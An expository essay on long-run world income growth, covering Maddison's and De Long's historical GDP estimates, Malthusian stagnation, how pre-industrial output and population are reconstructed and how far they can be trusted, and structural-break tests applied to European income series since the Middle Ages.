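# Breaks in long-run world income growth, and how comparable transitions are identified

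## What the record shows and how to read it

World income per person is the value of everything the world produces in a year divided by the number of people alive. Economic historians have estimated it as far back as the first century, with more guesswork the further back they go. By their estimates, it hardly rose for most of the past two thousand years. Then income per person began to climb in a few countries, most of them around the North Sea, and during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries it climbed almost everywhere.

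Most of the figures in use come from the work of Angus Maddison, an economist who estimated national incomes for periods before governments measured them. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, put world income per person at 445 dollars in the year 1, 667 dollars in 1820 and 6,049 dollars in 2001, all at 1990 prices. Income per person thus rose by half over eighteen centuries, then ninefold in less than two. Maddison's successors have revised the numbers, and the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) gives an increase of 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, or nearly fourteenfold.

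Sustained income growth began at different times in different countries. CORE Econ's *Unit 1 Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, a chapter of an economics textbook, dates its start to about 1650 in Britain, about 1870 in Japan, and the second half of the twentieth century in China and India, where living standards had fallen while western Europe's were taking off. In some countries growth has yet to start. Incomes already differed widely between regions by 1820. Bolt and van Zanden, two economic historians who work on the Maddison Project, estimate income per person in that year at about 2,300 dollars in Western Europe (at 2011 prices) and between 800 and 1,100 in most other regions.

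The year 1820 is somewhat doubtful as a turning point because Maddison's table has no columns between 1700 and 1820, or between 1820 and 1870. A turn in 1780 or 1840 would look much the same in such a table. According to Bolt and van Zanden, 1820 is also the first year with estimates for every major region. Even for the best-documented countries, historians disagree about the date by a century or more.

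There were inventions and short periods of growth even while incomes hardly rose over the long run. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper on that year's economics award, plots incomes in Sweden and Britain from the fourteenth century to the start of the eighteenth. They went up and down, with almost no growth overall, although heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press were all in use. Other places also had short periods of growth, which historians call efflorescences. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, notes that none lasted more than a few generations before war, epidemics or natural disasters erased the gains.

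### Units and rates

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. World output is the total for all countries, and income per person is GDP divided by population. Estimates for past centuries have to include what people grew and made for themselves, since a farming family that sold little would otherwise appear to have had almost no income. GDP per person is an average, so it doesn't show how income was distributed. It also leaves out leisure, unpaid work at home and the depletion of natural resources. The last omission can be large. CORE Econ cites a study of Indonesia in which growth of 7.1 percent a year between 1971 and 1984 fell to 4.0 percent after the researchers subtracted the loss of oil, forests and soil.

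To compare incomes across countries and centuries, economists convert them into international dollars. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* defines an international dollar as a unit that buys the same quantity and quality of goods in any place and year, based on United States prices in a chosen year. World income per person in 1820 is 667 dollars in Maddison's 1990 prices and 1,174 dollars in the 2011 prices that Bolt and van Zanden use. Most of that gap comes from the change of unit, and a small part from revised estimates. It is therefore safe to compare ratios within one series, but not levels from different series.

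A growth rate is a percentage change per year. Over a long period economists quote the compound rate, the constant yearly percentage that would turn the first value into the last. A quantity growing at a rate *r* doubles after *T* years, where (1 + *r*)^*T* = 2. For small rates, *T* is roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. World income per person grew by 2.92 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, which gives a doubling time of 70 / 2.92, or about 24 years. Between 1500 and 1820 it grew by 0.05 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of about 1,400 years.

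The shortcut assumes a steady growth rate. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Uneven development on a global scale* shows how it fails for China, where income per person grew by an average of 4.52 percent a year from 1960 to 2010. The shortcut gives a doubling time of about 15 years, but the first doubling took 22 years and the next took 13 because growth was speeding up.

### Why output grew when incomes did not

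Before 1820, total world output grew much faster than income per person. Output grew almost sevenfold between the year 1 and 1820, but population grew four and a half times, so income per person rose by only half. The table below gives Maddison's growth rates in percent per year, and its last column uses the rule of 70 to estimate doubling times.

| Period | World output | Population | Income per person | Doubling time of income per person |
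|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | no growth |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1,400 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1,400 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 130 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 54 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 80 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90 | 1.93 | 2.92 | 24 years |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 50 years |

The output column shows that growth was already accelerating many centuries before the first factory, while the income column shows almost no growth before 1820 and then a tenfold increase in the rate. Much of the disagreement over when growth "took off" starts with which column people use.

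The standard explanation for the gap between the columns goes back to the English clergyman Thomas Malthus and his 1798 *Essay on the Principle of Population*.

1. Farmers adopt a better technique, such as a new crop or a heavier plough, and the same land yields more food.
2. Better-fed families have more children or lose fewer of them, so births exceed deaths.
3. Population grows while the amount of land stays fixed, and each additional worker has a smaller or poorer plot to farm.
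4. Income per person falls until births and deaths balance again. By then it is back about where it began, and the only lasting result of the better technique is a larger population.

The same mechanism also works in reverse. When plague reached England in 1348 it cut the population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million within about three years. Max Roser, in Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020), describes what followed: survivors abandoned the worst land, and yearly income per person rose from about £800 to over £1,000 in less than five years, then to nearly £1,200 by the end of the century. On those numbers total output fell by about a third while population fell by almost half. After 1450 the English economy more than doubled in two hundred years, population grew just as fast, and income per person stood still. (A strict Malthusian would have expected income to *fall*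 as people filled up the land again. That it held steady suggests some improvement in technique underneath.)

Researchers dispute how well this describes the whole pre-industrial world. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compares countries and finds that places with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but not significantly richer ones, as the mechanism predicts. However, VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* reports that studies following European countries over time often find a link between income and population growth but offer little support for the idea that this link held incomes down. These findings could both be right if the mechanism worked over many generations, so that it determined where a society ended up but had little effect within any given century.

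Maddison rejected the picture of "Malthusian torpor" in Western Europe. By his estimates, income per person there fell after the Roman Empire, then grew slowly from the eleventh century on, reaching 1,204 dollars in 1820, compared with 450 in the year 1. The economic historian Gregory Clark disagrees. In *The Logic of the Malthusian*, a chapter on the pre-industrial economy, he concludes that the average person in the farming societies of 1800 was, if anything, worse off than their remote ancestors. Clark reasoned largely from the Malthusian model, while Maddison relied on fragmentary evidence and a good deal of judgement.

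The four steps allow for lasting growth in incomes if technique improves fast enough to outpace population. The St. Louis Fed's *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England* (2023) raises this possibility for England, where shrinking land per person had offset technical progress before 1650. Roser dates England's escape from this pattern to about 1685, when population and income per person began to rise together.

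### Linear and logarithmic charts

Most people know this history from the "hockey stick" chart, a long flat line with a near-vertical rise at the right-hand edge. The shape is weaker evidence of a break in growth than it looks, because any quantity that grows by a constant percentage for long enough will produce it.

On a linear chart, where each centimetre of height stands for the same amount, a quantity that grows by a steady 2 percent a year appears to stagnate for centuries and then explode. It doubles every 35 years, so the line is at half its final height 35 years before the end of the chart, at a quarter 70 years before the end, and at less than one percent 245 years before the end, too low to tell from the axis. The apparent date of the explosion depends on where the chart stops, so extending the chart by another 200 years moves the explosion 200 years later.

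On a logarithmic scale, which CORE Econ calls a ratio scale, every doubling has the same height, so the step from 500 to 1,000 dollars is as tall as the step from 20,000 to 40,000. Constant growth appears as a straight line, and faster growth as a steeper one. The line bends only where the growth rate changes.

World income per person also bends upward on a logarithmic chart, so the modern rise is not an illusion of the linear scale, though that scale exaggerates how sudden it was. On Maddison's figures, income per person rose by little more than half a doubling between the year 1 and 1820, an average pace of one doubling in about 3,100 years. Between 1820 and 2001 it rose by more than three doublings, or about one every 57 years. The line for world output bends more gently because it was already getting steeper before 1820.

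### Three meanings of "break"

People who write about a break in growth may mean any of three things, and each has its own look on a logarithmic chart.

One kind of break is a jump in level, where the line steps up or down and then continues at its old slope. England after the Black Death is close to this, since the gain came from a single loss of population and could not be repeated. Pierre Perron's *Great Crash, Oil Price Shock and Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989), a study of American economic series, treats the crash of 1929 as a sudden change of level.

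Another kind of break is a lasting change in the growth rate. The line need not jump, but its slope changes. Perron found such a break in the United States' national product at the oil price shock of 1973, after which growth was slower. The two kinds can also coincide. Estima, a maker of statistical software, calls a pure change of level a "crash", a pure change of slope a "join", and both at once a "full break". A change of slope matters far more for living standards in the long run. A 50 percent jump in level makes people 50 percent richer and no more, whereas a rise in the growth rate from 0.05 to 1.3 percent a year is barely noticeable after one year but multiplies income by about 3.6 over a century.

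The remaining meaning is a steady rise in the growth rate itself. The line curves upward throughout, with no step or corner, so no date separates one regime from another. Ron Nielsen defends this reading, a minority position among students of growth, in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017). He holds that output and population each followed a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises along with its level. Income per person is then one hyperbola divided by another, which can stay almost constant for a very long time before it shoots up, even though neither curve changed course. He therefore considers it a mistake to divide the history of income into a slow part and a fast part.

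The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that output and population followed such curves is mixed. World output grew faster in each successive period up to 1913, which supports steady acceleration. So does Bolt and van Zanden's finding that income per person almost doubled between 1820 and 1900, doubled again in about 60 years, and then again in slightly under 40. But growth in income per person slowed between 1913 and 1950, and after 1973 it fell to half its previous rate. Maddison's world table has only five estimates before 1820, the first two a thousand years apart, which is too few to show whether growth sped up suddenly or gradually.

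### The two revolutions

Two episodes are reference points in almost all of this literature. The agricultural revolution was the change from hunting and gathering to farming, which began in several regions from about 10,000 BCE. Farming fed far more people on the same land, though by Malthus's logic they need not have lived any better. The Industrial Revolution was the mechanisation of British production, first in cotton spinning and then more widely with steam power and iron. Historians usually date it to about 1760 to 1830. Other countries adopted its methods over the next century and a half.

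The date of the break in income, if there was one, depends on the series used and on what counts as a break. Its cause is harder to establish, because an explanation has to cover both the timing and the fact that growth did not die out as it had in the earlier efflorescences. It is also unclear whether anything else in history belongs in the same class. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre ranks the rise in income since 1820 among the most profound shifts in human life since the adoption of farming. But farming shows up mainly in population, while industry shows up in both population and income per person, so a list of comparable transitions depends on which of these its compiler counts.

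## Reconstructed income before 1800 and its reliability

Governments in western Europe and North America began to publish regular national accounts around the time of the Second World War. Historians have had to reconstruct earlier figures from sources that vary enormously. They have estate accounts listing acres, harvests and livestock for medieval England, but very little for most of Africa before 1950. A chart of world income joins measured and assumed figures in one line, so it matters which parts of the line are assumed.

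### Adding up output where records survive

Economists can calculate GDP from incomes, spending or output, and with perfect records all three would give the same total. For the centuries before 1870, historians usually use output because few records of profits and rents survive. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, the economic historian Broadberry describes how he and his colleagues estimated GDP from output for England from 1270 and Great Britain from 1700.

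1. For farming, they multiply the acreage of each crop by its yield, and the number of animals by the share giving milk, meat or wool and by the yield of each. The numbers come from medieval manor accounts, then from inventories of dead farmers' estates, then from farmers' own books. Prices turn bushels and fleeces into a common value.
2. For industry, they follow the main trades one by one. Customs records give exports of wool and cloth, a reconstruction of every blast furnace gives iron, and the titles in the British Library give book production.
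3. For services they rely mostly on indirect signs. Government grows with its revenue, and trade with the amount of goods people brought to market. They assume that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as population.
4. They combine the three sectors using weights from a detailed table of the British economy in 1841, which they project backwards with the output and price series.
5. They divide the total by population, which they take from parish registers after 1541 and, before that, from the number of tenants on a sample of manors.

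Much of this reconstruction uses counted data, but some of it relies on assumptions. Housing, for example, is assumed to grow in step with population, so it cannot show any growth per person, which slightly biases the estimate towards stagnation. Even so, estimated English income per person rose by 0.76 percent a year in the half-century after the Black Death and by 0.82 percent a year between the 1650s and 1700, with long plateaus in between. The average from the 1270s to 1700 was 0.18 percent a year. Broadberry also finds that medieval western Europe was substantially richer than Maddison had thought, so its later growth was more gradual.

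### The short-cut method

Few countries have records like England's. Where they are missing, historians infer farm output from how much food people would have wanted to buy, and the rest of the economy from the size of towns. The version that Broadberry sets out comes from the economic historian Robert Allen. Food consumption per person, *c*, depends on the real price of food, the real price of everything else, and real income per person, *y*:

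ln *c* = constant − 0.6 ln(food price) + 0.1 ln(other prices) + 0.5 ln *y*

The three coefficients are elasticities. For example, a 1 percent rise in income raises food consumption by about half a percent. They must sum to zero, because doubling every price and every income would leave people buying the same food. Allen took plausible values from studies of modern developing countries. Real wages usually stand in for income. Multiplying *c* by population gives farm output, provided the country fed itself. Total output is then farm output divided by (1 − *u*), where *u* is the non-farm share of output. The share of people living in towns stands in for *u*.

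Suppose wages rise by 10 percent while prices and population stay constant, and the urban share rises from 10 to 15 percent. Food consumption rises by a factor of 1.1^0.5, or about 5 percent, and farm output rises by the same amount. The ratio of total output to farm output rises from 1/0.90 to 1/0.85, or about 6 percent, so total output grows by about 11 percent.

If daily wages and urbanization don't change, the short-cut method estimates no change in income, even if families work more days in the year or weave cloth in their villages. Broadberry finds that the English did work more and more days between the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution, and that this explains most of the gap between flat daily wages and rising output. Historians have used the method for Italy, Spain, Poland, France and Spanish America, among others. They later checked it against tithe records in Spain, and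 against the acreage and yields of the main crops in India.

Some research teams grade the reliability of their own figures. They call a figure "good" if they judge it to be within 5 to 15 percent of the truth, a "rough estimate" if within 15 to 25 percent, and a "conjecture" if more than 25 percent off. They rate the Dutch series before 1510 a "rough estimate", the Chinese series for the Song and Ming dynasties "good", and the Japanese series before 1150 a "conjecture". These margins are judgements with no real statistical basis. Bolt and van Zanden grade whole regions on a different four-point scale. For 1820, they give five of eight regions the lowest mark and the other three the second lowest.

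Errors of this size have a smaller effect on annual growth rates when they are spread over a long period. If the estimate of world income were 20 percent too high in 1500 and 20 percent too low in 1820, the growth rate between those years would be too low by about 0.13 percentage points a year. That error is more than twice Maddison's entire estimate of growth for the period, 0.05 percent a year, so such figures cannot establish whether world income grew slowly or not at all. The same error is only a tenth of the average growth rate since 1820.

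### The Maddison Project and its prices

Most of these national series are included in the Maddison Project Database. The current release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. Thirteen of them have income estimates reaching back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre, which hosts the project, concludes from these estimates that there were pockets of growth before 1820 but that the world economy accelerated only afterwards.

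The reconstructions cover only thirteen countries, so a world average for any year before 1820 has to combine the few countries available with older guesses for everyone else. Broadberry and Fukao combined them this way in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*. Part of their table follows, in 1990 international dollars per person.

| Year | World | Great Britain | Italy | China | India |
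|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 717 | 1,041 | 1,533 | 852 | 600 |
| 1600 | 763 | 1,037 | 1,363 | 859 | 682 |
| 1700 | 812 | 1,513 | 1,476 | 1,089 | 622 |
| 1750 | 719 | 1,695 | 1,533 | 749 | 573 |
| 1800 | 702 | 2,097 | 1,363 | 654 | 569 |
| 1870 | 884 | 3,657 | 1,542 | 530 | 533 |

In these estimates, world income is slightly lower in 1800 than in 1500, then rises by a quarter over the next seventy years. British income doubled while Chinese income fell by 40 percent in a single century. The Chinese fall looks fairly solid, since Bolt and van Zanden report that two independent teams found a decline of about a third. The world average was therefore flat partly because a very large country was getting poorer while a few small ones got richer.

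The estimates also depend on which year's prices are used. Researchers need price surveys to convert incomes into international dollars, and they have good ones only for recent decades. They therefore fix each country's income level in one benchmark year and work backwards using the country's own growth rates. Changing the benchmark year doesn't change a country's growth rates, but it shifts its whole income history up or down. If the benchmark year is 2011, when oil was expensive, Iraq comes out as the richest country in the world in 1820.

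Bolt and van Zanden tested three options by comparing each with independent studies of countries' relative incomes before 1940 and by counting how many estimates fell below the income needed to survive.

| Price benchmark | Fit with independent comparisons (R²) | Estimates below subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.65 | 184 (1.0%) |
| 2011 | about 0.57 | 312 (1.8%) |
| All available surveys since 1950 | about 0.57 | 386 (2.6%) |

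The Maddison Project switched to multiple benchmarks in 2018, but the results clashed with what economic historians believed, so the project largely returned to Maddison's approach, as Bolt and van Zanden explain in *Maddison Project Database 2020* (2020). Their 2024 paper behind the current release, *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, keeps the 1990 benchmark for earlier history, uses 2011 prices for the years since 1990, and adds a correction for Britain and the United States in 1909. These decisions are sensible, but they mean that a belief about the minimum possible income helped to select the dataset, so the scarcity of incomes below that minimum in the data is weak evidence that such incomes were rare.

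Recent revisions have left estimates for the early centuries mostly unchanged. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, updated in July 2026, still uses the 2023 release, and for years before 1820 it applies the growth rates from Maddison's own last database (2010). The World Inequality Lab's *WID national accounts series* (2025) offers new yearly estimates for the whole world, but only from 1800 onward.

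### World output back to one million BCE

Maddison's figures go back only to the year 1. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) goes back a million years further, and several attempts to model the whole of economic history use its series.

1. He took world population from a compilation that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993.
2. He plotted Maddison's estimates of world income per person since 1820 against the growth rate of population. Up to the Second World War the two rose together closely: each extra percentage point of population growth went with 1,165 dollars more income.
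3. He assumed that the same relation held before 1820, and read income off the speed at which population was growing.
4. He scaled growth since 1800 up by a further factor of four, to allow for new kinds of goods.
5. He multiplied income by population to get world output.

The fourth step adjusts for new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800. In some economic models, if the range of goods is four times as wide, a given income is worth four times as much. De Long wrote that he chose the factor of four "somewhat arbitrarily", and he also published two alternatives. One omits the adjustment. The other holds income constant before 1500 and uses Maddison's preferred growth rates from 1500 to 1820.

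| Year | De Long's preferred series | Without the new-goods adjustment | Constant income before 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 93 | 344 | 115 |
| 1 | 109 | 404 | 115 |
| 1000 | 133 | 494 | 115 |
| 1500 | 138 | 512 | 115 |
| 1800 | 195 | 722 | 210 |
| 1850 | 300 | 788 | 300 |
| 1900 | 679 | 1,263 | 679 |
| 2000 | 6,539 | 6,103 | 6,539 |

In De Long's preferred series, which adjusts for the absence of modern goods, income per person stays between about 90 and 200 dollars until 1800, then rises more than thirtyfold by 2000. Without the adjustment, it rises about eightfold. The figure of 93 dollars should not be taken literally as an income, since it comes to 25 cents a day and Maddison put the lowest plausible average at 400 dollars a year. Newberry reviewed the available datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and prefers the unadjusted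 series. Newberry objects to the arbitrary multiplier and doubts that people with no experience of modern goods felt their absence as keenly as De Long would. The unadjusted series is the right one for comparing past incomes with a survival minimum.

All the columns are flat in the early millennia, and in each case the flatness is an assumption. World population grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. On De Long's slope relating income to population growth, that rate implies an income only about 80 dollars above the level at which population stops growing, which is near 340 dollars in his unadjusted table. The calculation uses no price, wage or harvest data from before 1820. When Equitable Growth reprinted the paper in 2014 as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, De Long added that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by inferring poverty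 from slow population growth.

That is a reasonable inference, and De Long openly addressed the method to readers who were "enough of a Malthusian" to accept it. But because the series assumes Malthusian stagnation, a researcher who finds stagnation in it cannot count that as separate evidence for Malthus. Much the same is true of the flat early centuries in Maddison's estimates. De Long reports that Maddison's preferred method held income constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820, and set growth at 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and eastern Europe and 0.2 percent in western Europe.

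The early output figures add little to the population figures, so a curve fitted to early world output is close to one fitted to early world population. In De Long's preferred series, output grows about 159-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, with population growing 106-fold and income per person 1.5-fold.

### Where the early population figures come from

Kremer took most of his pre-modern population numbers from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Maddison also relied on it heavily for the years before 1500. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. Sometimes they worked backwards from the earliest census, which is sound if one knows the births, deaths and migration in between, but they seldom did. For Burma they had a count of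 houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, but they gave population estimates back to 400 BCE.

Elsewhere they assigned the same growth rate to places they thought were similar. For 35 percent of countries, population grows by an identical percentage between the years 1 and 1000. They also preferred totals that fitted a smoothly rising exponential curve, and they often inferred how many people a region could support from the kind of economy it had. Newberry notes that for the period before 10,000 BCE they drew partly on the density of modern gorilla populations.

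McEvedy and Jones were frank about all this, but later users were less so. De Long reassured readers that published estimates of world population mostly agree, but warned that agreement did not make them correct. The warning was needed because, as Guinnane shows, McEvedy and Jones had deliberately kept their totals close to earlier ones. Newberry similarly finds that newer datasets in the wider literature mostly adjust older ones. HYDE is a widely used database of past population and land use, and its own estimates of its uncertainty are 10 percent for 1800, 75 percent for the year 1 and 95 percent for 10,000 BCE.

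De Long's early income estimates are partly circular. McEvedy and Jones inferred some populations from their idea of the economy, and De Long then inferred income from the growth of those populations. The small rises and dips in his early series, such as the fall from 494 dollars in 1000 to 331 in 1300, therefore deserve no weight.

Average population growth over the twelve thousand years before 1800 was very slow, even if the earliest estimates are badly wrong. Kremer's estimates of world population rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 900 million in 1800, or 0.05 percent a year. If the true starting figure were ten times larger, the rate would be 0.03 percent, and if it were ten times smaller, 0.07 percent. Showing whether this slow growth means that people were poor requires other evidence.

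### Heights and food

Skeletons offer a partial check on income estimates, because children who are badly fed and often sick grow into shorter adults. De Long's 2014 additions draw on work by the economic historian Richard Steckel. Adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches, compared with 69 inches for men today and for male hunter-gatherers before farming. Heights show no consistent trend between the start of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1750, people in Britain, Sweden and Norway were four inches shorter than they are now, which fits an average diet of about 2,000 calories a day.

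This evidence does not depend on Maddison's guesses or on population estimates, and it does point to poverty, but it is an imprecise measure of income. Disease as well as hunger stunts children, and richer people spend most of their extra money on things other than calories. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, estimated across 113 countries that a 1 percent higher income goes with only 0.18 percent more calories. At that rate, a society whose income doubled would eat just 14 percent more, and the gain might appear in better clothes and houses long before it appeared in bones. Heights make a large, lasting rise in food consumption unlikely, but they could easily fail to reveal a doubling of income like the one Broadberry and Fukao find in Britain.

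### Running modern growth backwards

One argument that income growth has sped up does not depend on ancient data. Pritchett calculated what poor countries' incomes would have been in 1870 if they had since grown as fast as the United States. Many would have been below 100 dollars a year, too little to survive on, so these countries must have grown more slowly. The same reasoning implies that world income must once have grown more slowly than it does now.

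World income per person rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, to 13.7 times its initial level. That is a compound rate of 13.7^(1/200) − 1, or 1.3 percent a year. Growth must have been slower over the previous two centuries. At the same rate, average income in 1620 would have been 86 dollars a year at 2011 prices, about one-fourteenth of the 1,174 dollars in 1820, whereas Bolt and van Zanden put subsistence at 694 dollars in the same prices.

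The argument depends on a floor for average income, which Pritchett sets at 250 dollars in 1985 prices. He supports this figure with evidence on incomes, diet and child mortality. The lowest five-year average in the international data he used was 275 dollars, in Ethiopia in the early 1960s. At 250 dollars, he predicts that people would eat about 1,600 calories a day, a level that countries have rarely recorded outside famine or war. He also predicts that 765 of every 1,000 young children would die, while a population must lose fewer than 600 to sustain itself.

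Growth before 1820 must therefore have been slower on average. Given the floor of 694 dollars, income cannot have grown by more than 0.26 percent a year between 1620 and 1820. Even if true income in 1820 was 50 percent higher than estimated, the maximum would be 0.47 percent a year, while growth since 1820 would still be 1.1 percent.

The growth rate therefore rose, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any Malthusian assumption. The arithmetic is consistent with either a sudden break or a gradual rise in the growth rate over several centuries. Income could also have been higher in some earlier century and then fallen, because the ceiling applies to average growth between two dates, not to growth in every year between them.

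The date when growth began is almost as uncertain. At 1.3 percent a year, income would have taken 40 years to rise from the floor to its 1820 level, so growth at that pace could have started around 1780. But growth was slower at first. At 0.54 percent, Maddison's rate for 1820 to 1870, it could have started around 1720, or earlier if the floor was lower. The ceiling also applies only to the world average. Britain or Holland could have been growing for centuries while most of the world was not, and only their own yearly series can show when their growth began.

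## Statistical tests for breaks in national income series

Yearly national series can date a change in growth much more precisely than a world average that covers only a handful of dates, but they are very volatile. In the Dutch figures, income per person falls by 15.6 percent in 1546 and rises by 24.2 percent in 1547. Van Zanden and Bolt, in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, doubt that such yearly changes should be taken literally. Because a historian can see a turning point almost anywhere in such a volatile series, econometricians have developed rules for choosing the date of a break and for judging whether chance alone could produce one of that size.

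### How the test works

If a historian names the date of a possible break in advance, economists can use a simple method called a Chow test. They fit a single straight line to the logarithm of income, then separate lines before and after the date, and check how much closer the two lines come to the data. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, so researchers now usually treat the date as unknown and search for it.

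1. Fit one trend, log *y* = *a* + *bt*, to all *T* years, and add up the squared distances between the line and the data. Call the total *S*₀.
2. Decide which dates are admissible. A line through three or four years means little, so researchers exclude a share of the years at each end, commonly 15 percent.
3. For every admissible date *k*, fit one line up to *k* and another after it, and add up the squared distances from both. Call this total *S*(*k*).
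4. Calculate *F*(*k*) = [(*S*₀ − *S*(*k*)) / 2] / [*S*(*k*) / (*T* − 4)]. The 2 stands for the extra intercept and slope, and the 4 for all the coefficients in the two lines.
5. Take the date with the largest *F* as the estimated break. That largest value is the sup-F statistic.
6. Compare it with a critical value that allows for the search.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and searching hundreds of dates makes it more likely that random noise will look like a break at one of them. The ordinary critical value for a single date is therefore too low. Boldea and Hall recommend simulating the correct value. The researcher fits the unbroken line, multiplies each year's deviation from it by a random number, such as plus or minus one with equal probability, and adds the results back to the line to create an artificial series with realistic noise and no break. The researcher then repeats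 the search on 400 to 1,000 such series and records the largest F-statistic from each, called the sup-F. The critical value is the sup-F that only one in twenty of the series exceeds.

A test that excludes the ends of a series cannot find breaks there. In an English series from 1270 to 1870, a 15 percent margin excludes 90 years at each end, so the latest break date the test can consider is about 1780. It could not find a break in 1820, however large it was.

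Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the procedure to several breaks in 1998. For a given number of breaks, they choose the set of dates that makes the fitted lines closest to the data. A 750-year series contains 281,625 possible segments, so a computer can measure the fit of each one once and then search for the best chain of segments from start to finish. To decide how many breaks there are, the researcher first tests for one break against none, then keeps that break and searches for another inside each of the two segments, and continues until a test finds no further break. Because each round can produce a false alarm, Boldea and Hall advise using a 1 percent threshold in each of up to five rounds, which holds the overall risk to 5 percent.

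Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, point out that this sequence can stop too early. If growth speeds up temporarily and then returns to its old rate, a single break fits badly, and the researcher may stop before testing for two. They therefore recommend starting with a test of no breaks against any number up to a maximum.

The standard theory behind tests for breaks assumes that no shocks are permanent. If every good or bad year changes income permanently, the series drifts far from any straight line for decades at a time and looks much like a trend with breaks. Econometricians have devised tests that are valid whether shocks fade or last, but historians of income have rarely used them.

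### Six countries since the Middle Ages

*War, pandemics, and modern economic growth in Europe* (Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero, 2022) applied the Bai and Perron procedure to yearly income per person in six western European countries. The series start between 1270 and 1348 and end in 2019. For the early centuries, England stands in for the United Kingdom, the province of Holland for the Netherlands, and northern and central Italy for the whole of Italy. Each period between breaks, or regime, had to last at least 8 to 12 percent of the series, or roughly 60 to 90 years.

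| Country | Last year of each regime before a break | Trend growth in successive regimes (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1350, 1434, 1526, 1628, 1708, 1834, 1919 | 0.11, 0.21, 0.14, −0.02, 0.77, 0.33, 0.99, 2.07 |
| Netherlands | 1576, 1651, 1806, 1949 | 0.24, 0.10, 0.19, 0.80, 2.16 |
| France | 1356, 1555, 1655, 1815, 1938 | 0.17, −0.09, 0.25, −0.03, 1.28, 2.57 |
| Italy | 1340, 1412, 1630, 1710, 1803, 1873, 1952 | −0.34, 0.12, −0.16, −0.13, −0.45, −0.01, 0.83, 2.33 |
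| Spain | 1341, 1403, 1462, 1572, 1635, 1814, 1871, 1961 | 0.06, −0.33, 0.26, 0.32, −0.58, 0.18, 0.43, 0.74, 2.59 |
| Sweden | 1362, 1455, 1523, 1608, 1716, 1829, 1892, 1956 | −0.15, −0.23, 0.28, −0.19, 0.28, −0.16, 1.06, 2.24, 1.81 |

Britain's growth from 1629 to 1708 was more than twice as fast as any earlier expansion in the six countries. France, Italy, Spain and Sweden all had long periods of falling income before 1800, while Britain and the Netherlands had no substantial ones. In most of continental Europe, growth became irreversible only from the Napoleonic Wars onwards.

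Many of the breaks fall near a war or an epidemic: the Black Death, the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars, the two world wars. Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero claim only that the dates coincide. The coincidence is less impressive than it sounds because Europe was so often at war. The conflicts they name between 1337, when the Hundred Years' War began, and 1815 cover about half of those years, so a date drawn at random from that span would have about an even chance of falling during one.

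The link with the Black Death has further problems. The breaks in Italy and Spain come slightly too early, with 95 percent confidence intervals that end in 1343, three years before the epidemic began. In Britain, France and Sweden, the first regime is at most a year longer than the shortest in that country's series. The minimum regime length may therefore have helped to place those breaks near the plague.

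Growth rates after the plague are evidence against a uniform response, since income rose in Britain and Italy but fell in Spain and Sweden. The proposed explanation is that Spain and Sweden were frontier economies with plenty of land and few people, so the survivors did not benefit from having more land each.

The two researchers also estimated how long shocks last, using a parameter *d*. A shock fades quickly if *d* is 0, fades slowly if it is between 0 and 1, and is permanent if it is 1 or above. The estimates are above 1 for all the regimes that began around the world wars. They conclude that the Black Death was also a permanent shock in Spain, but the value of 1.07 they quote comes from the years 1277 to 1341, before the plague. Values that high also cast some doubt on the break dates, because the standard break test assumes that shocks fade.

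### Persistent growth or efflorescences

Stephen Broadberry and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who led much of the work on the English and Dutch series, hold that income around the North Sea grew slowly but persistently from the fourteenth century. The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone interprets the same numbers as bursts of growth, which he calls efflorescences, that ended in stagnation. In *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021), he finds no sustained strong growth in north-western Europe before 1750, and perhaps none before 1800. He adds that incomes there had not risen much above the peaks that Italy and China reached centuries earlier. His best case is Holland, where income per person in 1800–07 was only 4.4 percent higher than in the 1590s.

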